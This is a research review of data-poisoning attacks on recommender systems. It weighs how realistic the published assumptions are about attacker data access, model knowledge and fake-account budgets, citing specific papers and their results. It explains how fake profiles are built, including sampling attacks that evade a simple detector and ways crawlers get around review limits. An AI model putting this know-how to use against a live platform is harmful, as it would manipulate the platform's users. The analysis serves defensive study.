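# How realistic are the attackers in recommender poisoning research? Data access, model knowledge and fake-account budgets

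## How fake users poison a recommender, and what researchers assume about the attacker

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large catalogue, such as films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which estimates what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of everybody else. This behaviour is recorded in a rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Some entries are star ratings, but on real services they are more often implicit feedback, meaning clicks, views or purchases that the system treats as signs of interest.

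Anyone who can open an account can add a row to that table, and recommender poisoning takes advantage of this. An attacker opens a number of accounts, uses them to rate or click a selection of items, and waits for the recommender to learn from the result. Typically the attacker is a seller who wants a product to reach more people, or wants a competitor's product to reach fewer. (Older papers call the same thing shilling.)

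Since 2016, researchers have published a series of attacks that can put a chosen item in front of a large share of users with a few fake accounts per hundred real ones. The experiments usually give the attacker a great deal of information, including every real user's ratings and the design of the recommender. An attack's success in these experiments doesn't show that an outsider could get this information on a working platform.

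### A four-user example

Suppose a film service has four real users and four films, and an attacker adds two accounts.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Cleo | – | 3 | 1 | – |
| Dan | 5 | – | – | – |
| Fake 1 | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |

To predict what Ana would give a film, the recommender averages the ratings of everyone who has seen it, weighting each person by the number of films that person and Ana rated the same. It then recommends the unseen film with the highest predicted rating.

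Without the fake rows, only Ben has rated film T, and he gave it a 2, so the prediction for T is 2 for everyone else. The recommender suggests film B to Ana and Dan (prediction 3) and film A to Cleo (prediction 5). With the fake rows added, Ana agrees with each fake account on two films and with Ben on one, so her prediction for T becomes (1×2 + 2×5 + 2×5) / 5 = 4.4, and T replaces B at the top of her list. The prediction for T rises to 4 for both Dan and Cleo. T therefore replaces B for Dan, but Cleo still gets film A because its prediction is still 5.

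Film T is the target item, the one the attacker wants to promote. Films A and C are filler items. A fake account and its ratings together form a fake profile. Without the filler ratings, the fake accounts would not have agreed with any real user on any film, so their weight would have been zero and the prediction for T would have stayed at 2.

The example also shows why two common measures of success can disagree. The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of evaluated real users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. With K = 1, and leaving out Ben because he has already rated T, the hit ratio rises from zero to two thirds. Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted rating, here (2.4 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.1 stars. Cleo adds to the prediction shift but not to the hit ratio, because T's predicted rating rises without T becoming Cleo's top recommendation. The example's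 fake-user fraction, the number of fake profiles divided by the number of real users, is 50%, which is unrealistically high. Published attacks mostly use between 1% and 5%.

Larger systems replace the averaging rule with a trained model. A common choice is matrix factorization, the method that Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attack in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $x_u$, each item $i$ gets a list $y_i$ of the same length, and the predicted rating is the product $x_u^\top y_i$. Training chooses the numbers that minimize

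$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \left(r_{ui}-x_u^\top y_i\right)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of observed ratings $r_{ui}$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large values. Fake profiles simply add terms to the first sum. If their filler ratings resemble those of real users, their vectors end up close to those users' vectors, and their high ratings for the target drag the target's vector the same way.

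### The attacker's optimization problem

The earliest attacks used fixed rules. In the random attack, for instance, each fake profile rates randomly chosen filler items with scores drawn around the overall average. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead computed the fake ratings that would best serve the attacker's goal against a particular algorithm, and most later work builds on that idea.

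Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, give a clean statement of the problem. Let $X$ be the real users' data, $\hat X$ the fake profiles, and $\theta$ the parameters of the recommender, which produces predictions $R_\theta$ for real users and $\hat R_\theta$ for fake ones. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X,R_\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big).$$

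The optimization has two levels. On the right, the recommender trains on real and fake data together, which gives the parameters $\theta^*$. On the left, the attacker adjusts the fake profiles $\hat X$ to reduce the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, which is small when the trained recommender ranks the target item high for many real users. In principle, every change to $\hat X$ requires a new training run.

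Each assumption about the attacker corresponds to part of this expression. Knowledge of the data corresponds to $X$, since the training on the right requires the real users' rows or some substitute for them. Knowledge of the model corresponds to the architecture, $R_\theta$, and the training objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$. The account budget is the number of rows in $\hat X$. The definition of $\theta^*$ also implicitly assumes that every fake profile is present when the recommender trains.

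An attacker who does not know the recommender under attack (the victim model) can solve the problem on one they build themselves (the surrogate model) and hope that the resulting profiles also work on the victim. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the same two-level form, with either the victim or the surrogate as the model inside it. They say that attackers typically face a black box.

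Researchers can't compute the best attack exactly because there are too many possible fake datasets. With yes-or-no data, the number is 2 to the power of (fake users × items). Tang and colleagues' main experiment had 131 fake users and roughly 14,000 venues, which makes the exponent about 1.8 million. Researchers therefore approximate by treating whole-number ratings as continuous, replacing the hit ratio with a smoother function, or building the fake profiles one at a time.

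These shortcuts can make an attack weaker than its assumptions allow. Tang and colleagues found that earlier optimized attacks ignored how fake data alter the trained parameters, which is half of the calculation. On a synthetic dataset with 900 real and 100 fake users, they got an HR@10 of 0.568 when they traced the influence of the fake data through all 100 training steps, and 0.368 when they traced it through only the last five.

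### Which papers assumed what

Four assumptions recur in this literature: the attacker sees the full rating matrix, the attacker knows the recommender's architecture, the attacker controls fake profiles equal to one to five percent of real users, and the recommender trains once on the real and fake data combined. The last assumption implies that the survival rate, the share of fake profiles still in the training data when the model next trains, is 100%. The table covers papers by Li and colleagues; Fang, Gong and Liu; and Tang and colleagues, plus two others. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked recommenders that rank items by random walks over a network of users and items. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked neural networks.

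| Attack | Real ratings visible to attacker | Victim model | Fake-user fraction | Victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2016) | All | Algorithm and parameters known | A share α, varied | One fit to real plus fake data |
| Fang and colleagues (2018) | All | Known; separate tests without parameters or algorithm | 0.5–5%, default 3% | Same |
| Fang and colleagues (2020) | All; separate test with a subset | Known; separate test without the vector length | 0.3–5%, default 3% | Same |
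| Tang and colleagues (2020) | All | Mostly unknown, with a surrogate in its place | 1% | Same, from scratch |
| Huang and colleagues (2021) | All; separate test with 30% | Known; separate test with a different number of layers | 0.5–5%, default 1% | Same, averaged over 30 runs |

The papers' assumptions about data and training vary the least. Their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the model vary more, and several papers relax them in a separate test. Three of the papers (both Fang papers and the one by Huang and colleagues) also ran experiments in which a detector removes suspected fake users before training, so only their main results assume that every fake user survives.

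The usual labels don't show all of this. Fang and colleagues (2018) call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters, grey-box if the attacker knows only the algorithm, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. These labels cover only knowledge of the model. The attacker has the rating matrix in all three cases, so a paper can accurately call an attack black-box even when the attacker has every rating on the platform. Huang and colleagues include data in the label, defining a grey-box attacker as one who knows the algorithm and the training data.

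Some black-box attacks don't require knowledge of the victim recommender's structure or parameters. PoisonRec (2020), as described in the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), injects fake data, receives a reward based on the effect, and adjusts its strategy. In CopyAttack (2021), the attacker also controls "spy users", accounts used to check what the recommender shows after each injection. Both attacks need repeated feedback, so on a live platform the attacker would have to wait for the recommender to absorb one batch of fake data before learning anything for the next. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) avoids that problem by using a simulated recommender, and lists the size of real datasets, the resources needed for training and restrictions on access as practical complications. Other attacks mainly require data. The method in *Attacking Recommender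 Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) uses real users' profiles as templates for the fake ones, so the attacker needs genuine rating histories.

### Worst case or forecast

Li and colleagues concede that complete knowledge "seems extreme", but keep the assumption to find out how vulnerable these systems are in the worst case. That is a good reason, though it also means that readers would be mistaken to treat the resulting number as a forecast.

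Designing a defence and forecasting an attack call for different assumptions about the attacker. Designers of a defence should assume a strong attacker, because a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about machine learning generally and stresses that the converse doesn't hold, so a system that withstands a weak attacker may still fail against a stronger one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) grants that perfect knowledge is "potentially too pessimistic" but uses it to set a lower bound on a classifier's performance during an attack. Forecasting what a dishonest seller is likely to achieve on a given shopping site instead requires realistic values for data access, model knowledge, budget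 and survival. Overestimating all four will generally make the forecast too high.

A published success rate may understate the worst case, because it comes from one particular attack and a better one may exist under the same assumptions. Tang and colleagues' result on training steps suggests this, as does a result from Fang and colleagues (2020). They mostly got slightly higher hit ratios when they designed the fake profiles against 400 influential users rather than all users (0.257 against 0.249 on Amazon music data, with 1% fake users). If the all-users version had maximized the hit ratio, ignoring most of the users could not have improved on it. So a paper that overstates the threat by giving the attacker too much information can also understate it if the attack uses that information badly.

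*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) models attackers and defenders as players in a game with hidden information. It finds that defenders who optimize against the worst case do worse than those who prepare for the most probable one. The paper covers cybersecurity in general, so how much worse they would do when defending a recommender is an open question.

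The standard defence of strong assumptions is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. Li and colleagues cite it to defend their assumption of an all-knowing attacker. The principle justifies testing a recommender against someone who knows the algorithm, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the other assumptions.

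*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) accepts that attackers know the learning algorithm, but treats getting the training data or the trained model as "a more serious difficulty". It still assumes attackers have this knowledge, because an attacker who listens to the same network traffic as the detector sees roughly the same data. Recommender researchers need a similar argument for assuming that attackers can see the ratings. The usual one is that ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public and a crawler can collect them, but whether this is true depends on the platform.

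A defender should still be wary of relying on secret data. Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep a secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and an adversary cannot extract it by querying the system. A rating matrix fails the first condition because a platform cannot give its customers new histories. Most attackers may still lack the data, however.

The principle doesn't apply to the number of fake accounts, which depends on what the attacker can do and pay for. Li and colleagues give one factual argument for assuming strong model knowledge, which is that attackers can discover the algorithm and even its settings fairly easily, for example through insiders. But attackers with an insider are probably rarer than outsiders with purchased accounts.

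Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack. They found all six relevant in practice, but concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker, and that poisoning studies in particular assume control over impractically large fractions of the training data. They also noted that some attacks succeed on small budgets. The survey covers AI systems of every sort, many of which give outsiders no access to training data. Recommenders are unusual because ordinary users write their training data, so the survey's findings on restricted access probably make them look safer than they are. The conclusion about how much data an attacker can alter applies more directly, because on a recommender that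 amount depends on how many accounts the attacker can create and keep.

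## Checking whether the attacker could get the rating data

In their main experiments, all five attacks in the table above use the platform's complete rating matrix. How closely an outsider could match that data depends on what the recommender trains on and how much of it the platform shows to visitors.

### Sorting the signals

The check starts with a list of the signals the recommender trains on, such as ratings, purchases, clicks, viewing time and follows. Each signal then gets the label public, private or partly public. A signal is public if any visitor can see which user acted on which item, since filling in a cell of the rating matrix requires knowing both. It is private if only the platform and the user can see it. It is partly public if some outsiders can see it or each user can choose to show it.

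A signal isn't public in this sense if only its totals are visible. An attacker who sees that an item has 4,000 likes can tell that it is popular, but not which users liked it, and so can't fill in any cell of the user-item matrix.

Few companies publish a full list of their signals, but two large platforms come close. X (2026) has released code for its For You feed, and the documentation lists 15 actions that the model predicts for each post. A model needs records of an action to learn to predict it, so the 15 actions are effectively a list of training signals. YouTube lists its main signals on a help page. The table sorts both lists.

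| | Public | Partly public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: actions the model predicts | Reply, repost, quote, follow the author | Like | Click, open a profile, watch a video, expand a photo, share, pause on a post, mark "not interested", block, mute, report |
| YouTube: main signals | None | Channel subscriptions | Watch history, searches, likes, dislikes, "not interested", "don't recommend channel", survey answers |

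Only four of the 15 actions behind X's feed are public, and people presumably reply to or repost far fewer posts than they click on or pause over. An attacker who collected everything visible on X would therefore still lack most of the behaviour behind the feed. YouTube makes even less of this data public. Its homepage relies mainly on watch history, and YouTube also ranks videos by how long viewers stay and how they answer surveys. For a recommender of this kind, the assumption that an attacker has the full rating matrix is false unless the attacker has an insider or a leak.

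Platforms can change which data is public. Likes on X were public until June 2024, when the company hid them. Fortune (2024) reported that posts still appeared to show how many likes they had, but that only the author could see who had left them. NPR's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) noted that TikTok lets users choose who can view their liked videos. Platforms can also change which signals they train on. At the time of the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of Twitter's earlier code release, the system appeared not to predict implicit actions such as pausing on a post, but the 2026 code does. Because of both changes, a threat model that was fair for Twitter a few years ago would overstate an attacker's access to the data on X now.

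Attackers can get rating data most easily from shops and review sites, which publish reviews to help other customers. Amazon has reported that 125 million customers left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in one year, or about 12 each. But shops keep purchases and clicks private. If a shop's recommender trains mainly on those, the reviews give the attacker only a sample of the training data, and probably a skewed one, since many buyers never write a review.

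### How much a crawler can collect

A public signal is only useful if the attacker can collect enough of it, and Amazon has made this harder. Since 5 November 2024, Amazon has required people to log in to see more than a handful of reviews, according to *How To Scrape Amazon Reviews Using Python (2025)* (2025), a guide from the scraping company Unwrangle.

Even a logged-in account may not have full access to reviews. Shopifreaks' *Amazon lets some shoppers read only eight customer reviews per product* (2026) summarizes Fast Company's reporting on shoppers whom Amazon's anti-scraping systems had flagged as bots. They got no notice, and had to appeal by email and wait several business days to regain access. Amazon confirmed that the limits target unauthorized scraping and suggested that lockouts were rare, but would not say how many people they affected. A writer at Android Authority could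 not reproduce the restriction on a personal account. Both shoppers in the report said they didn't use AI browsing tools, so the system seems to catch some ordinary customers, but this doesn't show that it would catch a careful scraper.

Crawling is still possible despite these limits. Unwrangle's guide explains how to get around them, and attackers can spread requests over many accounts and internet addresses. But because crawling requires a login, the accounts that collect the reviews may attract attention, and an attacker who wants to use the same accounts for fake profiles would put them at risk before the attack starts.

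### An attack that has to collect its own data

Most papers skip the data collection stage. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Aiolli, Conti and colleagues) studies it experimentally. The attacker starts with no data, crawls part of a site, and builds fake profiles from what the crawl finds.

They treat the site as a network in which every user and every item has a page, and each rating links one user's page to one item's page. Requesting a page reveals all its links. The attacker has a limited number of requests, so the order matters. They compared several rules for choosing the next page among those already discovered:

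- **Random** picks any of them. A variant first flips a coin to decide between user pages and item pages.
- **Breadth-first** picks the page that has been waiting longest, which keeps the crawl close to where it started.
- **Backlink** picks the page with the most links found so far.
- **Backlink++** picks the page with the most links in total. This only works where a site shows the number in advance, as Booking.com does with its review counts.

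They also describe a rule based on PageRank, the link-scoring method from web search, but left it out of the results because it was too slow. In their small example, with five users and six items, the ideal order reveals every rating after five page requests, Backlink++ after six, backlink after seven and breadth-first after eight.

On the small datasets, backlink and backlink++ almost always covered more than 60% of the network within the request limit. Both random rules did poorly on every dataset.

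For the attack, the crawl started at the target item, which came from the second-most-popular fifth of the catalogue, and stopped after visiting 0.5% of all pages. The number of fake profiles was 5% of the number of users, and each profile rated 5% of the items. The victim was a nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts a user's ratings from those of the 40 most similar users, much like the four-user example in the previous section.

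All five attacks were old and rule-based. One was the random attack described earlier. The average attack is the same, except that it draws each filler rating around that item's own average. Two bandwagon attacks add high ratings for popular items. The sampling attack copies real users' profiles and adds a top rating for the target.

The paper uses seven datasets. Density is the share of cells in the rating matrix that contain a rating.

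| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Density | Attacks built from crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 35,485 | 1.13% | Worked, except after a random crawl |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 92,784 | 0.28% | Failed |
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 1,639 | 99,955 | 6.47% | Not reported |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,691 | 1,000,192 | 4.49% | Mostly missed the top ten |
| Goodreads | 18,891 | 25,475 | 1,378,001 | 0.29% | Failed |
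| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,164 | 19,999,645 | 0.55% | Failed |
| Netflix | 480,188 | 17,770 | 100,462,736 | 1.18% | Failed |

On the three datasets with detailed results (FilmTrust, BookCrossing and MovieLens 1M), the attacks consistently raised the target's rating by about one point. That usually wasn't enough to bring the target into the top ten. FilmTrust was the exception, which Aiolli and colleagues attribute to its small catalogue and how its ratings are distributed.

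The failures on the large datasets came despite a generous account budget. On Netflix, 5% of users is about 24,000 fake profiles, each with almost 900 ratings. The paper concludes that crawled data will usually not support a successful attack on a large system.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment makes the attack harder than it appears in some ways and easier in others. The stopping rule is strict. Based on the dataset's size, 0.5% of Netflix's pages is about 2,500 requests, which a crawler making one request a second would finish in under an hour. For FilmTrust, 0.5% is 18 pages. On a platform as large as Amazon, though, 0.5% of the pages for reviewing customers alone would be 625,000 pages.

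The experiment also makes generous assumptions about what the attacker can collect. Each item's page on the simulated site links to everyone who rated the item, and the average film in the Netflix data has more than 5,600 ratings. A flagged Amazon shopper, by contrast, sees eight reviews. The simulated site also never blocks the crawler.

The choice of attacks probably matters more. Four of the five need little beyond average ratings and popularity, which many shops show next to each product. An attacker at such a shop could build the fake profiles without crawling any user's history. The paper also reports failure on the largest datasets only for the crawled data, so it is unclear how much of that failure came from missing data and how much from attacks that would have performed poorly even with the full data.

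None of the attacks worked on BookCrossing, not even those built from the full rating matrix, so the result is no evidence that better data would have helped. Aiolli and colleagues consider BookCrossing the closest of the three datasets to a real platform, because it has many more items than users and few ratings. But it may not contain book ratings at all. It has one fewer user and one fewer item than the Last.fm music dataset that Huang and colleagues used. Its users average 49 ratings each with a standard deviation of only about 6, which is far more uniform than in any of the other six datasets. A mislabelled file seems a likely explanation.

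Aiolli and colleagues also checked whether simple statistics would expose the fake profiles. Their detector flagged a profile if either of two measures differed significantly from the average for real users. The first was how far the profile's ratings were from each item's average, with more weight on rarely rated items. The second was how much its filler ratings varied.

| Share of fake profiles detected | Four other attacks, full data | Four other attacks, crawled data | Sampling attack, all data |
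|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 98–100% | 84–100% | 6–10% |
| FilmTrust | 100% | 5–100%, mostly above 85% | 2–8% |
| BookCrossing | 100% | 0–32% | 0–7% |

The sampling attack nearly always escaped detection because its profiles are real ones with a single change. On FilmTrust, an attacker with 18 crawled pages could both promote an item and avoid this detector. That is the most worrying result in the paper, though it applies to a site with only 1,507 users. The paper gives detection rates but not the number of real users wrongly flagged, which a platform would need to know before removing anyone.

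Aiolli and colleagues also used the crawled data to list the most similar users or items, then compared that list with the true one. The overlap reached 65% on a mid-size dataset and 90% on a small one. Breadth-first crawling did about as well as backlink++ at this, even though it covers little of the network, because it stays near the starting point. On Goodreads it was the only rule that worked for finding similar users. An attacker with one item to promote may therefore need only a small, well-chosen part of the matrix.

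### Attacks designed for partial data

Fang and colleagues tested something close to this in their 2020 paper. Their attacker first sees the users who rated the target item, then the other items those users rated, then the users who rated those items, and so on until a set amount of data is visible. The attacker picks influential users and designs the fake profiles from that data alone. The fake-user fraction is 3%. The attacker knows that the victim uses matrix factorization but doesn't know the length of its vectors.

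With the full data and the same 3%, the attack raised HR@10 from below 0.002 to 0.417 on Amazon music ratings and 0.543 on Yelp. The paper plots the partial-data results as curves, without figures. The hit ratio falls as the attacker sees fewer ratings, but stays higher than with the stronger of Li and colleagues' two attacks under the same restriction. A wrong guess about the vector length makes little difference.

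This reply to Aiolli and colleagues has some merit. Both of Fang and colleagues' datasets are sparser than BookCrossing, with densities of about 0.06% and 0.17%, so sparse data alone doesn't protect a recommender. An attacker would also need only a handful of page requests to collect the ratings closest to a typical target, because the average item in the music data has about six ratings and the average user ten.

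The experiment still assumes that the attacker knows the type of recommender, sees every rating on each page revealed, and controls about 265 fake profiles in the music data or 346 on Yelp. Most importantly, it assumes that the ratings the attacker sees are the same ones the victim trains on. If a shop bases its recommendations on purchases, an attacker would see reviews instead, and these might not reveal similar tastes.

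Huang and colleagues do give figures for partial data, from MovieLens 1M with 5% fake users.

| Attack | HR@10, all ratings visible | HR@10, 30% of ratings visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 |
| Matrix-factorization attack | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.0099 | 0.0092 |

Hiding 70% of the ratings barely weakened the attack. The result was almost the same (0.0091) when the attacker instead saw all the ratings of 30% of users. However, 30% of this dataset is 300,000 ratings spread evenly over the whole site. A crawler would more likely collect ratings concentrated in a few areas around its starting points.

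The random attack is at least as informative. It uses almost no data and still achieves over 60% of the increase that the best attack gets from the complete matrix. In this experiment, most of the damage didn't depend on access to other users' histories at all. (All of these hit ratios are tiny. Even the best attack reached only about one user in a hundred.)

In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) instead trained their attack mostly on data from another platform. They first compared what 13 earlier attacks need. By their count, ten require all the target platform's data, including the attacks by Li and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. The other three learn from the recommendations that the target platform displays.

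Such comparisons are a useful first filter but not always reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation* (2025), a later attack paper with a similar table, lists two of those ten, TrialAttack and RecUP, as needing only part of the data. Elsewhere in their paper, Zeng and colleagues describe another of the ten, RAPU, as an attack on incomplete data. A reader who relies on one attack should check the threat model in that attack's own paper.

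PC-Attack has four steps. The attacker first trains a neural network on Yelp data to recognize patterns in how users and items connect, without using the identity of any user or item. The attacker then collects up to 10% of the target platform's data, starting from a popular item and moving to its buyers and the other things they bought. Next, the attacker adjusts the network to simulate the platform's data after a successful attack, with the target item similar to everything else. Finally, the attacker builds each fake profile from the target item, items that the target's simulated fans have in common, and some popular items as cover.

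Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with 50 fake profiles against seven recommenders on each of three datasets. They measured HR@50, which is easier to raise than HR@10.

| Target data | Real users | Fake-user fraction | HR@50, lowest to highest | Recommenders on which PC-Attack beat the random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 780 | 6.4% | 0.49–0.97 | 7 of 7 |
| Amazon automotive | 2,928 | 1.7% | 0.11–0.92 | 4 of 7 |
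| Amazon tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 4.1% | 0.07–0.97 | 2 of 7 |

The paper presents these as good results for an attacker with so little data, and PC-Attack often matches competing attacks that had the complete matrix. But the high hit ratios are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report hit ratios without an attack. On FilmTrust, 50 recommendations cover 7% of the catalogue, so some hits could occur by chance. PC-Attack also did worse than the random attack in 8 of the 21 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. Against one recommender on the tools data, it scored 0.20, while the random attack scored 0.88.

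Giving PC-Attack the complete target data improved the result in only 11 of the 21 cases. So either the extra data matter little, or differences between runs are large enough to hide the benefit.

PC-Attack still assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many users and items the platform has, can see who has already interacted with the target, and can follow a popular item to its buyers and their other purchases. Zeng and colleagues argue that this information is typically available, and point to the popular items on Amazon's homepage. Their argument was fair for reviews at the time, but it is weaker now that Amazon limits how many reviews a suspected scraper can read.

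The 10% cap is also generous. For the automotive data it is about 2,000 interactions, but a tenth of one year's reviews and ratings on Amazon would be about 150 million. A real attacker would have far less than 10%, and the paper's tests on small datasets can't show how well the method would work with such a small share. In a test on FilmTrust, starting from a rarely rated item also gave much worse results than starting from a popular one.

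More recent papers tend to assume the attacker has less data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the attacker a percentage of the matrix, arguing that platforms restrict access and that collecting data takes resources. It adds that designing attacks with full data leads to overestimates of how well they escape detection. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) assumes "public logs or historical snapshots", and *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes a portion of the training data. *Spattack* (2025), which attacks a different kind of system, says that access to all or most interaction histories is often unrealistic. *AlignPoison* (2026) needs no real users' histories, only the item catalogue and the ability to query the recommender and inject fake histories.

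If a paper's attack needs data that the platform keeps private, its headline result no longer applies, but the platform still faces some risk from simpler attacks. A better estimate is the same paper's result for the strongest attack that needs only public information, such as average ratings and popularity. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens 1M, that is the bandwagon attack's 0.0080 instead of the headline 0.0099.

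### Old datasets as a substitute

An attacker who can't crawl a platform might download a research dataset instead. *IndirectAD* partly justifies its assumption by noting that Amazon and Steam have made some of their data public. A dataset from the same platform would show which kinds of items people consume together and how heavily they favor popular ones. PC-Attack's results suggest that some of these patterns carry over between platforms. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Yelp with either of the Amazon datasets as the source, the hit ratios on FilmTrust changed by less than 0.05.

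The missing items are a bigger problem. A product launched this year doesn't appear in an old dataset, so the attacker can't find the users who bought it or the items they bought with it. Fang and colleagues' approach, which works outward from the target, couldn't start. The age of the standard datasets makes this worse. The FilmTrust data come from June 2011, and BookCrossing, if the label is right, comes from a four-week crawl in 2004. Many of the users in such data will have left or changed their habits, and some filler items may no longer be on sale.

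Research datasets also leave out much of what makes a real platform difficult. Huang and colleagues repeatedly removed users and artists with fewer than ten interactions from their Last.fm data, which cut it from 1,892 users to 701 and from 17,632 artists to 1,594. Such filtering removes the obscure items that attackers would most want to promote. FilmTrust also comes in different versions. The one Zeng and colleagues used has about half as many users as the one Aiolli and colleagues used and is more than four times as dense (5.1% against 1.1%). An attacker who tuned a method on the denser version would probably overestimate how well it would work on the site itself.

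The signal may differ as well. MovieLens records star ratings, and Huang and colleagues counted each one as a positive interaction to imitate implicit feedback. That treats a one-star rating as a sign of interest, and it can't recreate the clicks and viewing time of people who never rate anything.

It is unclear how much these differences would weaken an attack. To test this directly, researchers would design fake profiles from an old snapshot of a platform and inject them into a later one. Preferably, the attacker could see reviews, but only the victim could see purchases. None of the four experiments above did this. PC-Attack comes closest, but it adjusts its network on data from the same snapshot that the victim trains on.

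## Checking whether the attacker could know the model

An attacker who has collected some rating data still has to predict how the platform will turn that data into recommendations. When a paper assumes that the attacker knows the model, this knowledge may include some or all of the model's family, architecture, hyperparameters and trained weights. The family is the general type of algorithm, such as matrix factorization. The architecture is the specific design, such as the length of the vectors or the number of layers in a neural network. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the penalty λ on large values. The trained weights are the numbers that training produces, such as the vectors $x_u$ and $y_i$.

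Knowing the model's current weights helps a poisoner less than one might expect, because the platform will train again on data that include the fake profiles. The weights that decide whether the attack works don't exist yet when the attacker designs it. To predict the outcome of that training, the attacker needs the data and the first three kinds of knowledge. Huang and colleagues' white-box attacker, for example, knows the structure, the hyperparameters and the training data, and trains a copy of the model. Leaked weights would probably help most if the attacker had no data, because the item vectors show which items the platform treats as similar.

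### What "black-box" can hide

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the victim as a black box because the attacker knows nothing about its model. But the attacker has every real user's interactions, and the paper calls the overall setting "gray-box". Tang and colleagues call nearly the same setting "black-box". *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) and *AlignPoison* use "black-box" only for an attacker who has neither the model nor the historical data.

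| Experiment | Paper's label | Real users' data | Knowledge of the model | Uses displayed recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, main test | White-box | All | Family, architecture, hyperparameters | No |
| Huang and colleagues, transfer test | Grey-box | All | Family | No |
| Tang and colleagues, transfer test | Black-box | All | None needed | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Grey-box attack on a black-box victim | All | None | No |
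| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box | None | Only that it uses collaborative filtering | Yes |
| *AlignPoison* | Black-box | None | No internal details | Yes, for any history submitted |

Xie and colleagues justify giving the attacker all the data by saying that attackers can use open interfaces or scrape public profiles, but this is possible only on some platforms.

### What a wrong guess costs

Tang and colleagues tested how well attacks carry over from a surrogate to a different victim. They used check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, and removed users and venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, which left about 13,100 users. Each attack produced 131 fake users. They trained every victim from scratch on the real and fake check-ins together. The attacker promoted five venues at once, and a user counted as a hit if any of the five appeared in their top 50 recommendations.

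The attacks used two surrogates. WRMF is a form of matrix factorization for implicit feedback. ItemAE is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, applied here to each venue's list of visitors. Both also served as victims, alongside four other models:

- NCF, a neural network that combines user and item vectors
- Mult-VAE, an autoencoder for users' histories
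- CML, which places users and items in a shared space and recommends whatever is nearest
- ItemCF, an older method that compares items by the users they share and learns no vectors

The attack that carried over best used WRMF as its surrogate and traced the influence of the fake data through the last tenth of training. These are its results for popular venues:

| Victim | HR@50 before attack | HR@50 after attack | Increase |
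|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same model as the surrogate) | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 0.0391 |
| ItemAE | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 0.0225 |
| NCF | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 0.0077 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 0.0725 |
| CML | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 0.0436 |
| ItemCF | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 0.1056 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that this attack transfers well to all the other models, but the increase on NCF was less than one percentage point. The largest increase was on ItemCF, arguably the victim least like the surrogate. Some recommenders seem much easier to poison than others, and in this experiment this difference mattered more than whether the attacker had guessed the model correctly.

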